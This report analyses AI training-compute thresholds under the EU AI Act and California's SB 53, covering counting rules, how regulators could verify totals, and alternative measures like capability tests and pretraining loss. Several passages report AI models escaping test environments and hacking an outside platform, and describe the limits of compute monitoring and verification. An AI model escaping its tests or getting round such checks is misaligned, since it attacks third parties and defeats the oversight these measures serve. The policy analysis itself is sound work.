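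The EU total is 27% higher than the total under the narrow reading of SB 53, which is close to the 30% error that the EU permits. A 30% margin around 1.12 × 10^26 extends from 7.8 × 10^25 to 1.46 × 10^26 and includes all the California totals so far. Better records can reduce an arithmetic error, but they can't settle whether synthetic data counts.

Including the parent model's training compute raises the EU total much more, to 2.92 × 10^26, which is 2.6 times as much. The guidelines exclude the parent's compute when a model is distilled from it, but include the compute used to train existing parameters. Both rules apply when developers delete part of a large model's parameters and then train what remains to imitate the original, as some do. The guidelines don't specify which rule takes priority in that case.

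The same choices would matter for the EU threshold if a model used a tenth as much compute at every step. Its total would be 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, which triggers the presumption of systemic risk. If the developer published the synthetic data, the total would fall to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, without any change to the model.

### The lack of a standard

The industry statement complains that there is "currently no standardized methodology" for measuring training compute, so figures from different companies may not be comparable. It asks the Commission to accept reasonable estimates and to support international work on a common method. Erben and colleagues agree that no standard exists. They propose three rules:

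- Developers count everything that directly updates the final parameters, along with any computation that produces training signals specific to the model.
- Developers report both a hardware estimate and an architecture estimate, and regulators compare an average of the two with the threshold.
- Developers need not track smaller items in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks.

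The proposal's main text specifies the geometric mean of the two estimates, but an annex specifies the harmonic mean. For estimates of 8.6 × 10^24 and 1.18 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.007 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.95 × 10^24, so the choice of mean would determine whether the model crosses the threshold.

The final guidelines require only one estimate and have no 20% rule. They match the Frontier Model Forum's brief on precision, recomputation and failed experiments, but the brief does not mention synthetic data. The brief is stricter about approximations, accepting only those that together change the total by less than 5%. It also suggests that a developer with several versions of one model above a threshold should report only the best one in a given period, such as six months.

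No formal technical standard appears to exist yet, but some developers have started to use the Commission's method as a template. *Thomson* gives the number of chips, running time, peak speed and utilisation for each stage of training, so readers can see what its developers counted and recalculate the total under a different rule.

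## Can anyone outside the developer check the total?

An outsider can sometimes show that a training total is badly wrong, but can rarely confirm that it is right. A LINPACK result is easier to check because, unlike in a training run, everyone solves the same kind of problem, a short calculation tests the answer, and the operators can run the benchmark again.

The Earth Simulator's record LINPACK run took about 6.4 hours. Repeating DeepSeek-V3's pre-training would occupy 2,048 GPUs for about 54 days, and nobody does that to check a figure. Outsiders can't calculate the total from the finished model alone either. They can count published parameters and work out how many are active for each token, but the file doesn't record how many tokens the model trained on. A model with 37 billion active parameters would have taken 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 5 trillion tokens and 3.3 × 10^24 on 15 trillion.

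Regulators depend on what developers tell them. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported training compute. Companies' other public claims are often hard to check too. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims about AI models from 12 developers and judged only 21% directly verifiable from the published information.

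### Checking a declared run

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document the compute, training time and known or estimated energy use of their general-purpose models, and the Commission can demand these documents. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers also notify the Commission when they commit chips to a large run, usually a few days to two weeks before it starts. The notification would give the number of chips, the expected utilisation and the shortest and longest planned durations, so the Commission could later compare the plan with the final figures.

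The easiest check is to compare the hardware and architecture estimates. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, but Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of 10 as evidence of non-compliance. Between those factors, a regulator would have to ask for more detail. For example, estimates of 4 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP differ by a factor of 7.5 and are on opposite sides of the EU threshold.

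Close agreement between the two estimates is weak evidence that the total is correct, because both use the developer's own figures. They may also be the same calculation, depending on how the developer found the utilisation.

Energy use offers a third estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate a 10-megawatt site with about 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt per chip. A run that used 10 million kilowatt-hours would then have taken about 10 million GPU-hours. At 40% of the H100's dense BF16 peak, that gives:

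10^7 hours × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 40% = 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP

If the developer had declared 5 × 10^24, the Commission would have good reason to ask questions. The electricity supplier has its own meter readings, but they normally cover a whole site, which may also be doing other work.

Many developers rent their chips, so the cloud company also has billing records of how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long. If a customer rented 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at their BF16 peak, or about 1.0 × 10^25 at 40% of peak. The records give an upper limit on the customer's compute, but they don't show how much of it went into one model.

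Data on network traffic and chip activity can narrow the range of estimates for total training compute. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though researchers have not systematically tested them on operators who don't cooperate.

Getting the cloud records may be harder than analyzing them. Erben and colleagues point out that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would need to get help from other governments or enforce EU law abroad. They suggest that a developer could instead voluntarily ask its cloud company to confirm the figures. This confirmation is less useful when the two companies belong to the same group.

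Employees may know about a run or a log that is missing from the official documents. The AI Act extends the EU's protection for whistleblowers to people who report violations of the Act, and Erben and colleagues propose secure channels for anonymous reports. A whistleblower can point investigators to the right records, but regulators can't count on one coming forward.

### Finding undeclared runs

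To find an undeclared training run, a regulator first needs to know who has enough chips for one. Cloud companies could identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering, and record who owns each customer and what it plans to use the chips for. The revoked Executive Order 14110 called for a basic version of this for foreign customers. These checks would not cover companies that train on their own chips.

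Regulators could find those companies by mapping large clusters. Erben and colleagues suggest starting with public announcements, such as Meta's plan to acquire 350,000 H100s, and requiring chip sellers to report large sales. Satellite images and energy data can reveal further sites. The researchers would reserve more intrusive monitoring for high-risk companies that regulators suspect of persistent fraud.

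Koopmanschap and Barten describe how far such mapping had got using mainly public sources. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to their owners but had located the sites of only 15%. Its coverage has grown since. A government could find more than 15%, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources.

Satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP within 90 days, a developer would need about 33,000 H100s running at 40% of peak, which would draw about 33 megawatts. Satellites should detect a single site of that size. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same time takes a tenth as many chips, so regulators there would depend more on sales records and customer identification. Newer chips use less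 energy per operation, which lowers the power needed to reach either threshold in that time.

Finding a cluster doesn't show what its owner did with it, so a regulator would still need the records that help with declared runs.

| Method | What it can establish | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing estimates | whether the developer's figures are consistent | the developer's documents |
| Energy use | a rough number of GPU-hours | meter readings, preferably for the training cluster alone |
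| Cloud records | an upper limit on a customer's compute | data from the cloud company |
| Whistleblowers | facts missing from the documents | an employee willing to speak, with legal protection |
| Customer identification | who rents enough chips | cooperation from cloud companies in several countries |
| Mapping clusters | who owns enough chips, and where | public records, satellite images, sales reports |

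### Outside estimates for closed models

Epoch AI publishes compute estimates even for models whose developers disclose very little. If it can find out which chips a developer used and for how long, it uses the hardware method. If it knows a model's size and how much data it was trained on, it uses the architecture method. Otherwise it may compare the model with similar ones, or work backward from benchmark scores.

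Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores because models of the same kind improve fairly predictably with more compute. Suppose that models trained with 10^25 FLOP score about 60 on a benchmark, and models trained with 10^26 FLOP score about 70. A closed model that scores 65 would be estimated at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. If its developer had reached that score with a third of the compute other models need, the estimate would be three times the true figure. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use this method for spot checks on models that seem to be well below a threshold.

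Epoch AI's database labels its estimates by confidence. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" means within a factor of 10, and "speculative" means within a factor of about 30. For an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the ranges are:

- confident: 1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25
- likely: 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26
- speculative: 1 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^26

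Even the "confident" range reaches down to the EU threshold, and a "likely" estimate can't place the model above or below either the EU or the US threshold.

Outsiders often lack even basic facts about the hardware. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covered only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs as of March 2025.

Outsiders can't work out a model's training compute from its developer's spending. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that went to renting H100s at an assumed $2 an hour, it would buy 5 billion GPU-hours, enough for about 7 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% of the BF16 peak. That is about 70 times the American threshold, but Anthropic might have spent most of the money on serving customers and on experiments.

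Developers of closed models rarely publish figures that could test an outside estimate. Anthropic did in December 2026, when it said that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and that outsiders had generally overestimated their compute. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports the statement. According to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes post-training. The statement contradicts any estimate that puts most of those models above 10^26 FLOP, but it gives no totals for particular models, so it can't be used to measure the error in an estimate for one of them.

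Reflection documented Beam in detail, so it allows a better test of the hardware method. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the running time, and assumed 50% utilisation, would have overestimated the training compute by a factor of about four. That error is too large for Epoch AI's "confident" label but well within its "likely" range.

### Logs for the whole company

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies account for all their compute, instead of reporting on one model at a time. Their accounting system has four steps:

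1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research jobs, the log also identifies the code and datasets. For jobs that run a finished model, it gives the model and the number of tokens, and in some cases whether the output feeds into training.
2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. It sorts the jobs by purpose and estimates how much time the chips were idle.
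3. It publishes the totals, for example every two weeks, with the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

A log of this kind can reveal that some GPU-hours are unaccounted for. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours to account for in two weeks. If its jobs and idle time add up to 30 million, it has to explain the other 3.6 million. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's task into two parts: checking that the compute the auditor can see matches the company's claims, and that there is no other compute. A log kept by the company helps mainly with the first. For the second, the auditor also needs an independent count of the chips.

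Dean and Larsen argue that the basic system alone would not be reliable enough if companies had strong reasons to misreport. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. The estimate assumes that companies adopt those measures and does not come from a trial. In the blog version (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

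A 6% error can't be compared directly with the Commission's 30% margin. The proposed log measures GPU-hours across a company, and converting those into FLOP requires knowing the utilisation of each job. An error that is small for the company could also be large for a single model. If the 6% applies to all of a company's compute, it would be 2 million GPU-hours every two weeks for the company with 100,000 chips, compared with less than 2.7 million for DeepSeek-V3's entire pre-training.

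The log would still make it easier to check one model's total, because an auditor could look up the jobs that contributed to it. These would include jobs that generated synthetic data, which can't be inferred from the finished model's size and may have run months earlier.

Checking the total requires access to a company's internal records. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic reports how it divides its compute among uses and says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to internal systems and data.

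*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits. At the highest level, auditors would inspect sites at short notice, test samples of the hardware and monitor continuously for deception. Ansari quotes the paper's conclusion that such audits are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

### Which hardware tools are ready

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify "today or in the near future". David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, says in the forum post *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the United Nations includes audits by people, which depend on access and trust, while David is writing about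 technical tools.

Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling the use of AI chips. The table gives the ratings most relevant to measuring or locating training compute.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | cloud billing records; classifying workloads where the operator cooperates; rough power monitoring; inspections of data centers |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | identifying cloud customers; registers of chips; locating a chip by how long its signals take to arrive |
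| Needs research and development | trusted counters on chips; proof of training; certifying work that runs on many GPUs |

The mechanisms usable now mostly show that chips exist and have been in use. Counting a model's operations directly is harder. NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but engineers use them for debugging, and an outsider has no guarantee that the readings are genuine. Ansari cites an estimate that trusted counters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Even then, someone would have to subtract any recomputation from the reading.

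Proof of training comes closest to repeating a LINPACK run. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's parameters and records the data used between saves. A verifier picks some of the intervals between saves at random, repeats the training for each one, and compares the resulting parameters with the saved ones. Each interval begins where the previous one ended, so the records have to cover all of training, from the initial parameters to the finished model.

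Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the records for 50 of them are false. If the verifier repeats 60 stretches chosen at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, using 6% of the original compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about 160,000 GPU-hours. The verifier has to allow small differences between its results and the records, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can round them differently. Ansari found that the methods still need research before they are both secure and efficient.

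Some chips can also run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what they ran. This could let a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the model. According to Ansari, however, the GPU versions did not yet support work spread over several chips in April 2026, and a large training run uses thousands.

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that current GPUs provide only "limited trusted telemetry", meaning data about their own activity that an outsider can rely on. Several research groups are therefore trying to measure GPU activity from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a prototype that records the electric current flowing to a GPU and checks whether the current fits the work the operator declared. The researchers tested it on 23.4 hours of recordings. The prototype needs a reliable reference recording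 of the declared work, and it checks the kind of work rather than counting operations.

A working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, outlines a larger system, still at the design stage, that operators could add to existing data centers. Devices on the network would record evidence of what the chips were doing. The operator would keep these records, which contain business secrets, and give the verifier only a signed digital fingerprint of each one. If the operator later changed a record, it would no longer match its fingerprint. The verifier could then choose records at random to be examined in a secure computer that reveals only the results both sides agreed to disclose.

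## Does an accurate total pick out the models the law is meant to cover?

An auditor with full access to a company's records might confirm that a model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The model would fall below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, even if it were one of the most capable in the world.

Statisticians call a measurement reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it tracks what people want to know. Height is easy to measure reliably. It is a fairly good guide to reading ability across a primary school, because older children tend to be taller and read better, but it is nearly useless within one class. Training compute has a similar weakness. It can distinguish a leading chatbot from a small research model, but it is a much poorer guide to which of two models is more capable when their training compute totals are within a factor of ten.

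### The case for a compute threshold

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, argued in 2024 that training compute was the best first filter available to regulators. More compute generally produces more capable models, which can do more damage. A developer can estimate the total before training starts. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares most small companies and universities. Erben and colleagues give similar reasons. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to look more closely at models above the threshold, for example by testing what those models can do, but not to use the total to decide which safety measures a developer must take.

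Much of the evidence for the link comes from the 2020 paper on scaling laws that introduced the 6 × P × D formula. It found that a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls with training compute C roughly as:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. The relationship is smooth enough for developers to use it to plan large runs, as long as they choose a suitable model size for each amount of compute and otherwise keep the same methods.

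The link to cost is simpler. At 40% of its BF16 peak, an H100 would need about 7 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP. At $2 an hour, that would cost $14 million, and 10^26 FLOP would cost $140 million.

A filter can catch a harmless model and give its developer unnecessary paperwork, or miss a dangerous model that then goes unexamined. Under EU law, the developer or the Commission can correct such mistakes case by case. California's legislators gave up some of that flexibility to win over opponents of SB 53. According to a California Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation, and raised the revenue level for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

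### Capable models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling paper, gave the strongest evidence against the American threshold. According to IT之家, some Claude models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms.

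The figure includes post-training, but McCandlish did not identify the models, and because the claim covers only "most" of them, the strongest could be above the threshold. It is also unclear whether the totals include compute used to generate synthetic data or to train any larger models that these models learned from. Whether such compute is counted can determine which side of California's threshold a model falls on.

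In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov writes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeding 10^26 FLOP, while several versions of the smaller Opus probably did not. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would be more than three times the actual figure if they took less than 10^26.

SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic if it had trained just one model above the threshold. However, the duty to publish information applies to each new frontier model, so it would not cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

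An incident at OpenAI in 2026 also raised doubts about the law's reach. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but in August it asked the state to strengthen it. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

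McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 threshold. The revenue test can't be the reason, since OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million. But SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk. Even if a lower compute threshold had brought the models under the law, OpenAI might not have had to report the hack.

### California's 2026 review

On November 18, 2026, California published recommendations for changing its AI safety laws. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the recommendations with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

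The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It would also expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. If the baseline applied to every company, 10^26 FLOP would no longer determine whether a company has any duties, though the state could still use a compute threshold to decide which companies have heavier ones.

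*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit to stricter rules. The report lists the choice of which companies to cover among the design decisions that will shape how California manages those risks for years. If the most informative incidents involve models below the threshold, the state loses some of the evidence it wanted the law to produce.

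### Why the same compute buys more capability

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI estimates the size of this effect from benchmark results and training compute data, which let its researchers distinguish gains due to better software from gains due to larger runs. Researchers often express the result as effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how much more efficient the methods have become.

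Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third every year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take:

- 3.3 × 10^25 after one year
- 1.1 × 10^25 after two years
- 3.7 × 10^24 after three years

At that rate, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would keep models with this capability under the law for only about two more years. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 produced a gain of roughly this size. McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

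Reinforcement learning operations do count toward the legal total, but a developer may get more capability from one of them than from one more operation of pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, though timing alone can't show how much of the acceleration they caused.

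Distillation can make a model's total a poor measure of its capability, even without a new algorithm. If a developer uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model and then 5 × 10^24 to train a smaller one on the parent's answers, the smaller model's total is less than 2% of the parent's, but it may still have much of the parent's skill at a particular task. The European Commission doesn't count the parent's training toward the smaller model's total, so the smaller model would be below even the EU threshold.

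Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. If it writes a million tokens to solve a hard problem, perhaps trying several approaches and checking each, it uses about 2 × 10^17 FLOP. Its training total is the same in both cases, but a regulator who saw only the short answer could badly underestimate what the model can do.

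These trends also affect proposals for international agreements to monitor large chip clusters. backslashN fears that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to train dangerous models, or already are. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov's rough guesses are that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that matching it with the newer methods would still take 10^26.

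### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 but called its 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026, the company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. McCandlish says the change might affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so may have more models between the two thresholds.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the lower figure. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as writing in October that a bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his November 30 argument that the rules could strengthen the companies they were meant to restrain, because wealthy companies can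 absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals.

EconoTimes puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That appears to conflict with McCandlish's statement, at least for Anthropic. A few of the largest runs may approach 10^27, but if some models below 10^26 advanced the frontier, using far less compute than the largest runs is a poor reason to exclude a model from the law.

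Sacks's concern about start-ups is stronger. At the assumed rental price, 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. But pre-training for both DeepSeek-V3 and Reflection's Beam took less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so companies can still build ambitious models well below the proposed threshold. A revenue test would protect small companies that exceed it. The table shows how three possible rules would treat invented cases.

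| Developer and model | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP and revenue over $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, 6 × 10^25 FLOP | exempt | covered | covered |
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | exempt | covered | exempt |
| New laboratory with billions in funding but no revenue, 2 × 10^26 FLOP | covered | covered | exempt |
| Large company, distilled model, 8 × 10^24 FLOP | exempt | exempt | exempt |

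Anthropic's proposal for large developers resembles the last column. How many companies it would cover depends on the definition of "large". Sacks's word "eventually" is also relevant, because a fixed revenue figure covers more companies as the industry grows.

Europe already uses 10^25 as its threshold, and the worry there is that it covers too many models. Nobody outside the companies has an exact count. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025, many of them by estimating their compute, and that figure is now a year and a half old. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of other closed models as they did for Claude, the true counts will be lower, especially above 10^26.

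The European and American complaints seem to contradict each other because they come from different aims. A law meant to cover the few most advanced models needs a higher threshold as training runs grow. If lawmakers want to cover every model with a dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and the number of covered models will rise even faster. The EU's duty to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art doesn't settle which aim should come first.

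Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. Covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would add about 14 to 16 models a year, so regulators' workload would stay fairly stable. But regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret. A model that was as dangerous as before could also no longer be covered because a competitor had trained a bigger one.

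### Capability and revenue tests

Testing a model's abilities comes closest to measuring what the law is about. If the danger is that a model can break into computer systems, evaluators can give it protected systems to attack. But the result depends on how much effort the evaluators make. A model may fail with a simple prompt and succeed with better software tools or a thousand times as many tokens, so a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one.

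Capability tests also can't be run on a model that a developer has only planned, though evaluators can test partly trained versions. Someone also has to decide which of the many thousands of new models deserve expensive testing, and Heim and Koessler would use compute to make that choice. A general benchmark score could help once a model exists, but a model with a modest overall score might still be unusually good at hacking.

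McCandlish wants regulators to consider both a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's proposed measures include the share of AI research and development done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents' actions. These measures describe what happens inside a company, so they could reveal a dangerous internal project before any model reaches the public, but they are much harder to define than a count of operations or a dollar amount.

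Revenue is easier to establish because companies already keep audited accounts. It indicates which companies can afford to comply but is a poor guide to how dangerous their models are. A strict revenue test would exclude the new laboratory in the table, however powerful its model was. California avoids this problem by using revenue only to decide which frontier developers have additional duties.

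### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring progress by pretraining loss, or the closely related perplexity. Both are lower for better models, which give higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a text. If a model gives three such tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average loss is 2 bits, so the perplexity is 2², or 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

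Pachocki proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, rather than a legal threshold (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI's behavior well enough.

Loss has one clear advantage over compute. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a third of the operations, only the compute total changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes the commentator Tenobrus, who prefers it to compute because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

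Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, wrote the reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but objects to using it alone as a limit because it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures Kaplan used for several OpenAI models. The index measures general capability, and higher scores are better.

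| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 or o3 but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet score 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

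Kaplan also objects that a developer could shift the measured loss by changing the training setup or the evaluation format. Kaplan's other concern is that a limit on loss would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be the more dangerous way to gain capabilities.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models with downloadable parameters, the capability score at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best score of any such model (range 35% to 75%). At that rate, if the best score would otherwise rise by 10 points a year, it would rise by about 5 under a cap. The result held for perplexity calculated on computer code, web text or a mixture of training data. The researchers are unsure whether it applies to closed models, and progress under a real cap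 might be faster because developers would concentrate on methods it didn't restrict.

The legal compute total includes reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out, but it doesn't reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms, as loss does. Neither measure changes when a finished model spends longer on an answer. Kaplan favors combining several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

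Companies also don't yet measure pretraining loss in a common way. Each calculates it with its own code, so Kaplan's comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI is valid for how quickly the loss fell but not for its level. A shared limit would require every developer to use the same test text and procedure. The text would also have to stay secret, because a developer that trained on it would lower its model's loss without making the model better at predicting other text.
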